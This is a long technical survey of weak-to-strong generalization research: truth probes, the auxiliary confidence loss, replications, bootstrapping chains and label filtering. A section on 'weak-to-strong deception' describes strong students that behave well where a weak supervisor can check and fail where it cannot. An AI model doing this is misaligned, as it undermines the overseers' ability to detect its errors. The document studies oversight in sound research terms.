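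A model probably represents what people believe more prominently than what is true, at least on topics where people are commonly mistaken. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people write what they believe. Collin Burns, who led both the 2022 work on latent knowledge and OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, argues that truth is useful for prediction too. If a passage has been accurate so far, the rest will probably also be accurate, so a model can predict it better by keeping track of whether its statements are true. This is a reason to expect a feature for truth, but not to expect it to be more prominent than a feature for opinion. In late 2022, Burns guessed that the language models of the time might represent only something like what a person would say is true.

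It is harder to say whether the supervisor's rule or the truth is simpler. The supervisor's rule looks more complicated, because a copy of it has to judge easy claims correctly, recognize the hard ones and judge those by tone. If the model already stores the truth of hard claims in a form that a linear probe can read, copying takes extra work. If judging a hard claim takes a long chain of reasoning, going by tone takes much less. A pretrained language model also has less to learn about people than the reporter in the vault, because it acquired a model of them in pretraining. Christiano and colleagues recognize that a reporter could reuse the predictor's knowledge of humans, but they set this possibility aside because the human simulator can be simpler than the direct translator even without it.

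Searches for a coherent labelling prefer labels that a model can predict from one another, but this may not rule out the supervisor's mistakes. Given the supervisor's labels on 999 of the claims, a model that has worked out the rule behind them can predict the last one, just as it could with 999 correct labels. There is encouraging evidence for unsupervised elicitation in general. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, used no human labels and came close to the performance of training on them in several tasks, including a test of common misconceptions. The popular answer on such a test is often wrong, so a model of popular opinion would do badly. But the correct answers are well documented in human writing, so the result is better evidence about recovering what informed people know than about recovering what nobody knows.

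### How much information it takes to choose

When truth and opinion both satisfy a technique's criteria, choosing between them takes more information. Burns argues that very little is needed, because he expects a capable language model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. One might be what the model itself takes to be true, another what people would say, and perhaps a third what a deceptive AI would say. Tracking what one particular person would think about every question would rarely be worthwhile for the model. If a search finds all these features, picking one of eight takes three yes-or-no decisions, and picking one of 1,024 takes ten.

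The two candidates in the example disagree on 200 hard claims. One reliable label on any of these is enough to choose between the candidates, whereas the 600 labels on easy claims don't help. Having few candidates therefore reduces the number of labels needed, but the labels still have to come from questions that the supervisor's ordinary judgement gets wrong. People can sometimes obtain such labels, for example by waiting to see whether a forecast comes true or by running a costly experiment to settle a disputed claim. This would be practical for a handful of labels but not for thousands.

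Burns also suggests a way to choose between the two features without labels. On questions that people know nothing about, a feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while a feature for the model's own knowledge should give a confident answer. This test relies on people being uncertain when they don't know the answer. It would fail for the supervisor in the example, who is just as decisive on hard claims as on easy ones. Experimenters could avoid questions with cues that sway people, but only if they know what the cues are.

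The number of candidates may also be much larger than Burns expects. Suppose a model represents 100 unrelated facts along 100 separate directions in its activations, with +1 for a statement that asserts the fact and −1 for one that denies it. Adding up the directions, each with either a plus or a minus sign, gives a feature that scores a statement and its negation as opposites, so it is perfectly consistent under negation. There are $2^{100}$ such features, and only one agrees with the truth on every fact. A label for one fact determines only that fact's sign, so finding this feature takes a label for each of the 100 facts.

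Real models are unlikely to keep their facts so separate, because they would then gain little from learning anything general. But they may well represent facts in groups, such as claims that one political party accepts and another rejects. A feature could then swap true and false for any of these groups and still satisfy the consistency criteria. Researchers could test this by collecting many features that satisfy the criteria in one model, then counting how many reliable labels it takes to find the one that best tracks the truth. If the count stays around ten as models grow and questions become more varied, Burns's reply holds up. If it grows with the number of topics, the criteria do little to identify the truth.

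### Whether copying people is easy enough to matter

The evidence that present-day students are bad at imitating their supervisors comes from supervisors that were small language models. To test the OpenAI team's conjecture that better imitators generalize worse, researchers could hold a student's skill at the task fixed and vary only how well it can predict the supervisor. They could pretrain two copies of a model on the same data, give one of them many extra examples of the supervisor's judgements on other tasks, and then finetune both on the same weak labels. If the copy with the extra examples reproduces more of the supervisor's errors, the ability to imitate is itself harmful.

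A similar test with people would use questions that have known answers and that most people get wrong in the same way. It would measure whether larger student models trained on people's labels reproduce more or fewer of these shared mistakes.

A model of opinion may also be possible but harder to learn than the truth. The ELK counterexamples depend on opinion being easier to learn in at least some cases. Researchers could compare the two on claims where truth and common belief disagree, by training one probe to predict the truth and another to predict what people say, then counting how many labels each needs to reach the same accuracy. The worry about complexity is mainly theoretical if the truth becomes relatively easier to read as models grow, but it is a practical problem if opinion does. In some experiments, an unsupervised probe has already picked up the opinion of a character in the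 prompt instead of the truth. But those experiments were designed to produce this result by making the opinion prominent, and they don't measure the balance between opinion and truth on ordinary questions.

Such comparisons are most informative where a model knows more than people do and someone can still check its answers. Chess is a good candidate, since there are large records of amateur games and programs that judge positions far better than amateurs can. A probe could look for both the move an ordinary player would recommend and the best move, in positions where the two differ. But records of expert play and published analysis also contain much of the truth about which moves are best, so a model trained only on amateur games and games against itself would give a cleaner comparison.

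## The auxiliary confidence loss

Confidence may be a property that true answers share, and it is the easiest such property to build into training. Burns and colleagues added a second term to the loss, called the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the strong student for being sure of its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. This method gave their best results on the language tasks.

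Ordinary finetuning on a yes-or-no task uses cross-entropy. If the student gives "true" a probability of $f$ and the target is $q$, the loss is

$$\text{CE}(f, q) = -q \log f - (1-q)\log(1-f)$$

which is smallest when $f$ equals $q$. The confidence loss for an input $x$ combines two such terms:

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f_t(x))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability the student gives to "true", and $f_w(x)$ is the probability the weak supervisor gave, which serves as the label. The third quantity, $\hat f_t(x)$, is the student's own answer rounded to a definite verdict: 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much that verdict counts. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms merge into one:

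$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

So the student still trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but its target is now a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own rounded answer.

The team set the threshold separately for each batch so that exactly half of the examples fell above it. The weight started at 0, rose linearly over the first 20% of training and then stayed at its maximum, 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The warm-up makes sense because a student early in finetuning may not yet have learned what the task is, which would make its own answers a poor guide.

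### Two students that start close together

Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a probability of 0.2. The student's target then depends on the weight and on whether the student's own answer falls above or below the threshold.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Target if the student is above the threshold | Target if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive finetuning) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

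With a threshold of 0.5 and a weak label of 0.2, naive finetuning moves both a student that gives the claim 0.55 and one that gives it 0.45 towards 0.2. If the confidence term has a weight $\alpha$ of 0.75, the first student moves up towards 0.80 and the second down towards 0.05. The two started close together, but the loss pushes them towards opposite answers and makes each more confident. The first student's target is $0.2 + 0.8\alpha$, which passes 0.5 when $\alpha$ reaches 0.375. With a maximum $\alpha$ of 0.75, that happens after a tenth of training, and from then on the student's own prediction outweighs the label.

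The loss therefore strengthens whatever the student already leans towards, including any pattern of mistakes it has learned from its supervisor. In the example of the thousand claims, the supervisor marks a false claim "true" because it sounds expert. A student that judges the claim correctly now has a target of 0.25 instead of 1, so training no longer pushes it to switch to the wrong answer. A student that has started to judge claims by their tone still has a target of 1, as under naive finetuning.

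Copying the labels also still gives a lower total loss. A student that copies all 1,000 labels agrees with both the labels and its own predictions. A truthful student agrees with its own predictions but misses 200 labels, and each miss now counts a quarter as much as before. Its disadvantage, measured as the weighted fraction of labels missed, falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, describes the problem in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but a pretrained student may start with a stronger prior for the truth. On this view, the confidence loss gives more weight to that prior, as updated by the end of the warm-up. The loss can preserve the student's good early state if the student learns the intended task before the supervisor's errors, as the accuracy curves from naive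 finetuning suggest, but not if it learns both equally quickly.

Burns and colleagues relate their loss to older methods for label noise and to self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They cite two papers from 2020 as evidence that self-training can reduce a supervisor's bias, which gives some reason to expect the loss to do more than reinforce the student's existing answers. But those answers have to be good enough at the start for training on them to improve the student.

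### What the balanced classes contribute

Marking exactly half of each batch as true builds into training the fact that the language tasks are balanced. The supervisor's labels may not reflect this balance, so the added information can correct a systematic bias toward one label.

Suppose that 50 of 100 claims are true, and a lenient supervisor accepts all of these plus 20 of the false ones, so it judges 80 claims correctly. A student might copy this leniency by giving the same 70 claims probabilities above 0.5, yet give every true claim a higher probability than any false one. Rounding the student's probabilities to true or false at a fixed threshold of 0.5 would repeat the supervisor's 20 mistakes, but setting the threshold at the median would make every answer correct.

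This works only because the experimenters know the right proportion. For unbalanced tasks, Burns and colleagues recommend computing the proportion from the weak supervisor's predictions. The lenient supervisor's predictions would give 70%, and the correction would be lost. The supervisor that judges by tone marks the correct number of claims true, 500 of the thousand, so balancing would not expose its errors either.

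Balancing also introduces some noise. The language tasks used batches of 32 examples, and a random batch rarely contains exactly 16 true ones. The count is off by a little over two on average, so even a perfect student would get about two wrong targets per batch from its own rounded answers.

Burns and colleagues found that balancing had little or no effect for most pairs of models and most datasets, though it made a significant difference in a few settings. So it probably doesn't account for most of the gains they report. Balancing is only practical when there are few possible answers, which restricts where the method applies. Chess moves and written replies, for example, have no obvious equivalent of "half the batch is true".

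### Results with small models as supervisors

The largest improvement came from pairing the smallest supervisor with the largest student. Burns and colleagues found that the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 0.25 with naive finetuning to nearly 0.8 with the confidence loss. On many datasets the student nearly reached its strong ceiling. GPT-4 trained with a supervisor at about GPT-2's level performed close to GPT-3.5's level.

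When the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. It also failed to help on some datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

Some arithmetic makes the dependence on the gap plausible. When student and supervisor disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the student is right on 89% of questions, the supervisor on 80%, and they disagree on 15%, the student must be right in 12 of every 15 disagreements. If they are equally accurate, the student is right in only half of the disagreements, and giving its answers more weight gains nothing on average. Favoring the student therefore helps only to the extent that it is already more accurate than the supervisor when its own answers start to count.

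The team also checked whether the gains came from copying fewer mistakes. The confidence loss considerably reduced agreement between student and supervisor, mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor's. The loss also made results depend less on when training stopped. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using correct labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop improved PGR by 0.15 under naive finetuning, but by only about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

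These results are evidence that the confidence loss helps against systematic errors, because a small language model's mistakes follow a pattern that a larger model partly learns. But the results might not carry over to a student that can easily predict its supervisor's mistakes.

The loss's settings would also be hard to choose in practice. The team did not tune them on GPT-4, but it could check its choices against correct labels. People supervising a superhuman model could not check this way whether the maximum weight should be 0.5 or 0.75, or whether the gap between supervisor and model was too small for the loss to help at all.

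### When the errors are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues ran three sets of experiments on how the form of the supervisor's errors changes the outcome. In the simplest, a synthetic set on science questions, students gained far more from labels with random errors than from labels whose errors they could reproduce. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and then labelled 13,000 for the students. The students could in principle have copied their supervisors perfectly, but agreement did not reach 100%, which the team attributes to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

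The next experiments used the language tasks themselves. Starting from correct labels, the team flipped just enough to match a weak model's accuracy, choosing which to flip in five different ways. With the weak model's own labels, this gave six sets of labels with equal accuracy.

| Which labels are wrong | What a student needs in order to reproduce the errors |
|---|---|
| those that the weak model itself got wrong | a sense of what a smaller model finds difficult |
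| a random selection | nothing helps on a new question |
| those on the longest prompts | the length of the prompt |
| those on the shortest prompts | the length of the prompt |
| those the strong ceiling model was least sure about | a sense of what a strong model finds difficult |
| those it was most confidently right about | a sense of what a strong model finds easy |

Generalization varied widely across the six kinds of error, and so did the benefit of the methods for improving it. When the errors came from a weak model, students often generalized well at first and then began to learn the errors, and the confidence loss reduced this later decline. The decline came much sooner when the errors were on the longest prompts, while accuracy often improved throughout training when the errors were random.

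Prompt length resembles a human bias in that it is a simple feature unrelated to the answer. If students pick up such a pattern early in training, a loss that relies on their early answers will be less useful. For the same reason, the weak-model results are poor evidence about a supervisor with a simple, consistent bias. Burns and colleagues warn that errors that generalize well are trivial to choose but are a poor stand-in for human ones.

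The last experiment is the one that put the supervisor's verdict in every prompt. The confidence loss lost nearly all its power there:

| Method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The spread is more than twice the average gain of 0.046, so the mean result is hard to distinguish from no gain. The team found real improvements on several tasks, which suggests that the benefit was concentrated there. If a student reads the verdict and learns to repeat it, its confident answer will match the label, so both terms of the loss will reinforce that answer.

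Human supervision probably falls somewhere between the two columns. Showing the verdict on only a random share of the prompts could reveal where the confidence loss stops having an advantage.

### Other ways to reward confidence

Before settling on their loss, Burns and colleagues tried rewarding confidence more directly. One version pushed the student's probability $p$ away from one half by adding $-(p-0.5)^2$ to the loss, and another penalized the entropy of the student's predictions. Both versions helped in preliminary experiments with linear probes, but they generally worked less well than the main loss when the team finetuned whole models. They did badly when one class was much more common than the other or without the balancing step.

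Another version multiplied the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescaled the products to add up to 1. If the supervisor gives "true" 0.2 and the student gives it 0.7, the products are 0.14 for "true" and 0.24 for "false", so the target for "true" is about 0.37, which favors the supervisor's answer. When the models disagree, the target favors the student's answer only if the student is more confident than the supervisor, whereas in the main loss the student only has to be above the threshold. This version beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but fell well short of the main loss. It doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, so it might be easier to adapt to written answers.

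General protections against bad labels didn't help either. The team tried stronger weight decay, dropout, restricting how much of the network could change, training the last layer first, a loss designed for noisy labels, averaging the model's weights over training, and requiring the same answers to reworded questions. Adding random noise to the weak labels made the supervisor harder to imitate, especially early on, but the students ended up no better. Selecting the labels the supervisor was most confident in helped only when the labels were very poor.

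Burns and colleagues did not fully tune these alternatives. They also point out that regularization could matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well. The failures are therefore only weak evidence about what would happen with a supervisor that is easy to imitate.

### A replication on open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with models anyone can download, using Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 (8 billion). The group finetuned them on 25 datasets, including those that Burns and colleagues had used, and measured PGR with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random true example above a random false one. The group excluded four datasets on which all the models scored nearly perfectly. On each of the other 21, the student outperformed its supervisor.

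The confidence loss, with a weight of 0.5, did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that favourable would occur about 1.3% of the time. But tests that take the size of the differences into account gave higher p-values, 0.135 for the mean and 0.079 for the median. Presumably many of the wins were small and some of the losses larger. EleutherAI concludes that the evidence for a benefit on a typical dataset is weak.

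The two findings are compatible. If compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, as EleutherAI assumes, its student used about 256 times as much compute as its supervisor. Burns and colleagues had seen little effect from the loss at gaps of similar size. The replication confirms weak-to-strong generalization on other models, but it does not test the large improvement reported at the largest gap.

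EleutherAI also tried other changes to the loss, and none was convincingly better than cross-entropy:

- It used the student's unrounded probability in the mixture, which amounts to a penalty on entropy. Rounding matters here. If the unrounded probability served as a fixed target, the student would already match it, and that term would have no effect except to shrink the pull of the label.
- It trained only on examples the student was unsure about, so that the labels could not overturn answers it was sure of.

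Besides changing the loss, the group had the student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels, and repeated the process once. This did not consistently help, and several uses of probes did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. EleutherAI suggests that naive finetuning may already elicit most of what a model of this size knows about these tasks, which would leave little for a better loss to recover. The group also notes that results varied a lot between datasets, so developers would need some reliable labels to check whether a method had worked.

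### Using the supervisor's doubt

Several later methods adjust the loss according to how sure the supervisor is. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* uses reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and label:

$$-f\log f_w - (1-f)\log(1-f_w)$$

When the supervisor is unsure and gives 0.5, reverse cross-entropy is the same for every $f$, so the label has no influence on the student. Ordinary cross-entropy would pull the student towards 0.5.

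*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) found that reverse cross-entropy works better on labels with low confidence and ordinary cross-entropy on labels with high confidence. Its confidence-adaptive loss combines them, with a cutoff that treats a chosen percentage of labels as low-confidence. On CAI-Harmless, a dataset about harmless answers, test accuracy with small GPT-2 models was as follows:

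| Supervisor and student | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Confidence loss of Burns and colleagues | Confidence-adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium | 93.05% | 93.00% | 92.81% | 93.44% |
| GPT-2, GPT-2 Large | 93.88% | 94.55% | 94.51% | 94.78% |
| GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large | 95.47% | 95.40% | 95.40% | 95.62% |

The adaptive loss did best in all three pairs, but never beat cross-entropy by more than a point. The confidence loss beat cross-entropy only in the pair with the widest gap, which is consistent with the earlier results. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) ran the confidence loss on the same dataset with a weight of only 0.2, because its small batches made the student's contribution unstable. It found a slight improvement, and somewhat better results when it replaced cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy.

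None of this helps with the supervisor that bases its labels on tone, because those labels are never uncertain. An adaptive loss would treat them all as reliable, and the student would have the usual incentive to copy them.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single supervisor with several weak models, whose differing errors might partly cancel. For each answer, the student predicts a distribution over possible probabilities rather than a single probability, to represent the variation among the supervisors' labels. The loss adds up the student's errors against each supervisor's label, and a further term pushes the student towards uncertainty where its answer conflicts with the labels. The method keeps the confidence term, so the student's own answer counts as an additional label. The paper also extends the method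 to text generation by converting the weak models' word probabilities into targets for the strong model.

The paper reports that this improved on weak supervision in both classification and generation. How well it handles systematic error depends heavily on whether the supervisors make different mistakes. If three supervisors are all swayed by tone, combining their labels will only make the pattern more consistent, and training will push a student that correctly disagrees to be less confident. The weights on the supervisors are also fixed in advance. In the theoretical setting of *Accuracy Is Not Value*, weights that ignore which errors the particular student picks up can make its error larger than necessary by a factor with no upper limit.

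### The student's confidence against a biased supervisor

The image experiments on spurious correlations are the most direct test of confidence against systematic errors. Liu and colleagues first finetuned the student on the supervisor's labels, then retrained it on the examples where it was most confident. For the retraining they used generalized cross-entropy, $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the weak label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Ordinary cross-entropy grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, but the generalized version never exceeds $1/q$, so a wrong label that the student finds very unlikely has less influence.

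The experiments covered two situations, a biased supervisor labelling balanced data and a balanced supervisor labelling imbalanced data. The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, including 32 of the 35 with a biased supervisor, the case that matters most here.

Removing one component at a time showed how much each contributed to accuracy when the supervisor was biased. Replacing the generalized loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, depending on the benchmark. Retraining on all the data instead of the most confident examples lowered it by 2.7 to 5.1 points. Selecting confident examples probably helped because it tended to drop the minority examples, which the biased supervisor often mislabelled.

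So confidence can help against a systematic error if the student is less sure on the examples the supervisor gets wrong. Unlike these frozen networks, a fully finetuned language model might learn to judge by tone and be as confident about an expert-sounding falsehood as about an easy truth. Selecting its most confident answers would then keep the supervisor's mistakes in the training data.

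## Bootstrapping through intermediate models and finetuning without labels

The confidence loss helped most when the student was far more capable than its supervisor, and did slight harm when the two were close. Naive finetuning on chess puzzles, by contrast, recovered a much larger share of the gap between supervisor and student when that gap was small. That suggests crossing a large gap in several small steps, using the ordinary loss at each step. Burns and colleagues tested this method, called bootstrapping. They also tried finetuning the strong student on unlabeled text from the task before training it on the supervisor's judgements.

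### A chain of supervisors

Paul Christiano proposed bootstrapping as a way of overseeing AI systems in 2014. A weak overseer who thinks for a long time may be able to judge an agent slightly smarter than the overseer. That agent can then oversee one that is slightly smarter still. In the version that Burns and colleagues tested, models label examples for one another:

1. Finetune model 1, the smallest, on correct labels.
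2. Have model 1 label new examples, and finetune the somewhat larger model 2 on those labels.
3. Have model 2 label another set of new examples, and finetune model 3 on those.
4. Continue in the same way up to the largest model.

This version leaves out the long thinking. Each model labels its examples without help, so the chain improves only if students are more accurate than the labels they receive.

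The chess experiments used two intermediate model sizes, making three rounds of weak-to-strong training with 50,000 new puzzles each. Under naive finetuning, accuracy levelled off as the gap between student and supervisor widened. With bootstrapping it kept rising, and the largest students gained the most.

A made-up example shows why small steps can help. Suppose a supervisor finds the best move in 30% of puzzles, and the strong ceilings of the next three model sizes are 40%, 50% and 60%. If a single jump to the largest model recovers a tenth of the gap, the student reaches 33%. If each student instead supervises the next, and each step recovers four tenths of its gap, the three students reach 34%, 40.4% and 48.2%.

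In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues think this makes sense, because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap widened, so there was less to gain from avoiding large steps. But a chain should gain a little even then. If every step in the example recovered a tenth of its gap, the last student would reach 35.6%, against 33% for the single jump. Perhaps this gain was too small to show up in the preliminary experiments. An intermediate model may also be a worse supervisor than its accuracy suggests, because the next model easily learns the mistakes that the intermediate model has picked up.

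A more recent test found no benefit from chains. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied training in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities a teacher gives to each next piece of text. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, first improved at the task through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Larger models then learned from it either directly or through a chain of intermediate sizes.

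| Student's parameters | Learning directly from the small expert | Learning through a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0% to 71.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Every chain did slightly worse than direct training, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. Reinforcement learning on the large model did better than any transfer from a weaker teacher, but it needs a reliable way to reward answers, which a weak supervisor may lack.

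### What happens to errors along a chain

A variation on the thousand claims shows which errors a chain can remove. Suppose the supervisor goes by tone on 200 of the claims and gets half of them wrong. On the other 800 it makes 100 mistakes at random. Each later model can recognize tone, and also makes some scattered mistakes of its own, fewer as the models grow. If each model labels a new set of 1,000 claims of the same kind, the numbers might be:

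| Labeller | Scattered errors | Errors from going by tone | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 100 | 860 |
| Model 3 | 15 | 100 | 885 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 100 | 900 |

Each student averages away the scattered errors in its labels, but it learns to judge the 200 claims by tone and labels the next set the same way. Adding more models would not remove the last 100 errors. With enough labels, model 4 would also get 900 claims right if it trained directly on the supervisor's labels, so in this example the chain gains nothing by the end.

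If model 2 had no grasp of tone, it could not learn the supervisor's pattern or pass it on to model 3, even if model 3 could have learned it. A chain could therefore protect a capable student from a bias by training it on labels from an intermediate model that cannot imitate the bias. This is unlikely to work when people provide the first labels, because a first student pretrained on human writing would probably recognize tone too.

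Small steps may also encourage students to copy their supervisor's errors. In the OpenAI experiments, students agreed less with those errors as the gap between student and supervisor grew, and a chain consists entirely of small gaps. Intermediate models can also add their own patterns, which the next model may learn.

One remedy is to remove doubtful labels at every step. *Trust Functions* (2026) did this on strategy games, using a large chess dataset and a chain of models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. At each step, a learned filter selected which of the current teacher's labels to use. Successive students scored 36.9, 40.1 and 48.2 with the filter, and 30.1, 34.2 and 39.1 without it. The filter's advantage was 6.8 points for the first student and 9.1 for the last, as one would expect if early errors continue to harm later students. How well this works against systematic errors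 depends on whether the filter can recognize them.

### Training a model on its own labels

A strong student that has surpassed its supervisor could also relabel the data for a second copy of the model to train on, which is called self-bootstrapping. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested it on eight datasets covering arithmetic, planning, fact-checking and other skills. They used models of 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, each supervising the next larger one.

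The first student gave more correct answers than its supervisor, but a second copy trained on the student's labels did worse than the first, which had trained on the supervisor's less accurate labels. Combining both sets of labels gave better results than using the student's alone, but worse than using only the supervisor's.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence and a lack of diversity in the student's labels. The strong student got some questions wrong that its supervisor had labelled correctly. Relabelling replaces those correct labels with the student's mistakes, and further training makes the model more confident in them. The evidence for overconfidence is indirect, since it comes from comparing which answers were right and wrong.

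A related explanation is that some errors are random and others are learnable. A strong model may find some of a weaker model's mistakes hard to predict, and it can average those away. But it can reproduce its own mistakes, because it has just made them. Similarly, a student that can fit its own labels exactly has no misfit, so the misfit inequality does not guarantee a gain.

These results do not necessarily conflict with those of the confidence loss, which also trains the student partly on its own answers. In each pair the student had less than four times as many parameters as its supervisor, and at small gaps the confidence loss did not beat naive finetuning either. Relabelling did not consistently help in EleutherAI's experiment, which used a larger gap. Searches for a coherent labelling also have a model label its own data, but they choose the labels jointly instead of accepting the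 model's first answers.

### Questions the supervisor cannot check

A strong student can also fail without copying its supervisor, by behaving well on the questions its supervisor understands and badly on the others, where the supervisor would not notice. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment* and tested for it by giving students two conflicting goals.

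Yang and colleagues trained a student mainly to be harmless, using 4,000 judgements from a weak model about which of two replies was less harmful. They then added a second goal. In one version, an extra term in the loss rewarded the student for moving further towards the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way. In another, the student also trained on 4,000 comparisons that rewarded helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. Yang and colleagues looked at the questions the student answered correctly without the second goal and wrongly with it.

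Their deception score is the share of these lost questions that the strong model knows and the weak model does not. A model counts as knowing a question if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. If the second goal makes the student lose 100 questions, and the strong model knows 40 of them that the weak model does not, the score is 0.4. In the reward-modelling experiments, all scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest supervisor. Scores rose as the gap between the models widened.

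A positive score does not by itself show that the student is exploiting its supervisor's ignorance. If 30% of the questions it could lose are known only to the strong model, losses spread evenly would give a score of 0.3. Yang and colleagues partly address this by comparing the score with the share of all questions that only the strong model knows. They found that with GPT-2 XL as the supervisor, the score grew faster than this share as the students became stronger, and they take this as a sign that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

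A simpler explanation is that the weak model's labels are least reliable on questions it doesn't know, so the student learns the right answers there less firmly, and a conflicting goal overturns those first. One of the paper's examples fits this. When a user asks how to steal electricity, the weak model gives the harmless reply a probability of only 0.43, while a strong model trained on correct labels gives it 0.99. The student trained on weak labels alone gives it 0.53, just enough to favor the right answer, and the second goal lowers that to 0.30. This drop can be explained without assuming that the student models what its supervisor doesn't know. Training only on correct, confident labels did not lower the scores, but it also leaves the student with no labels on the questions its supervisor doesn't know.

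A weak supervisor would miss these failures, whatever their cause. Bootstrapping placed one intermediate model between the weak supervisor and the final student, which was always Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters). This made the student more accurate and consistently lowered its deception score, though the problem remained substantial. Bootstrapping probably helped because the intermediate model knows some of the answers the weak supervisor doesn't.

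The second goal appeared only in the last step, so the intermediate model never had to trade harmlessness against helpfulness. If every model in a chain faced the same conflict, the intermediate ones might also get those questions wrong and pass on wrong labels. The experiments also included only one run of each configuration because of the cost.

### Finetuning on the task's text

Bootstrapping had failed on reward modelling, where naive finetuning usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Burns and colleagues got better results by finetuning the student on the text of the ChatGPT comparison data before giving it any weak labels. The student learned to predict the conversations and replies, ignoring which replies people had preferred. They call this generative finetuning, and it uses the same objective as pretraining.

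Finetuning without labels aims to make the task more salient to the model. A model that has to predict many replies needs to represent how they differ, and these differences may include the qualities people care about. Burns and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that a language model trained on online reviews, without being told which were favourable, came to represent sentiment prominently. Weak labels may then only need to pick out a feature that is already prominent.

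Generative finetuning raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. It also improved models trained on correct labels, so the team gave the strong ceiling the same finetuning. Otherwise, some of the student's gain would have come from the extra training alone. The improvement also appeared when the team finetuned the weak supervisors in this way. Generative finetuning brought PGR to about 0.3 to 0.4, roughly the level of the other two task families, when the team also used correct labels to choose the best point to stop training, which is not possible in practice.

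This result may involve some leakage. The training text included both the best-ranked and worst-ranked replies, so it did not directly reveal which replies people preferred. But people or stronger models may have written some of them, and predicting their text could teach the student what a good answer looks like. Future superhuman models would have no examples from anything more capable. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only.

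Generative finetuning doesn't change the labels, so copying a supervisor's systematic errors still gives the lowest loss. It can help only by changing which features the student learns first. Replies differ in tone and length as well as quality, and learning to predict them could make all three more prominent. If the supervisor judges replies by tone, generative finetuning might therefore make the supervisor's errors easier to copy. The gain in PGR suggests this was not the main effect when small models were the supervisors, but it might be with human supervisors.

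### Reading the answer after weak finetuning

Finetuning on weak labels can itself make a task more salient to the model, as the OpenAI probe experiment showed. Burns and colleagues connect this to a 2023 finding that finetuning on biased labels can make a model's answers very biased while leaving it with a strong linear representation of the intended concept.

Based on this, they suggest first finetuning on weak labels to make the concept easier to read, then extracting it with a simpler probing technique. The evidence so far supports only the first step, because the probe in their experiment learned from correct labels. A probe trained on the supervisor's labels would learn whatever best predicts them, including tone on the hard claims if the activations represent it.

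Finetuning on weak labels may also make the supervisor's mistakes easier to read from the model's activations. Researchers could test this by training one probe for the correct answer and one for the supervisor's answer, as with truth and opinion, and comparing them before and after finetuning. If the probe for the supervisor's answer improves more, finetuning makes the truth harder to find without correct labels, even though it makes the truth easier to read with them.

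## Training only on labels that are likely to be right

The methods so far leave the supervisor's mistakes in the training data and try to keep the student from learning them. Developers could also train only on labels that are likely to be right. They can filter out the supervisor's doubtful labels, or collect labels only on tasks easy enough for the supervisor to judge reliably. Both approaches give cleaner labels but less data. If the supervisor's errors are systematic, the result depends on which mistakes remain.

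### Keeping the labels the supervisor is sure of

The simplest filter is confidence thresholding, which keeps only the labels to which the supervisor assigned the highest probability. Burns and colleagues trained students on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the weak model was most confident. This helped only when the labels were very bad, around 60% accurate. The benefit disappeared once the labels were 70% to 80% accurate, both on the language tasks and in chess.

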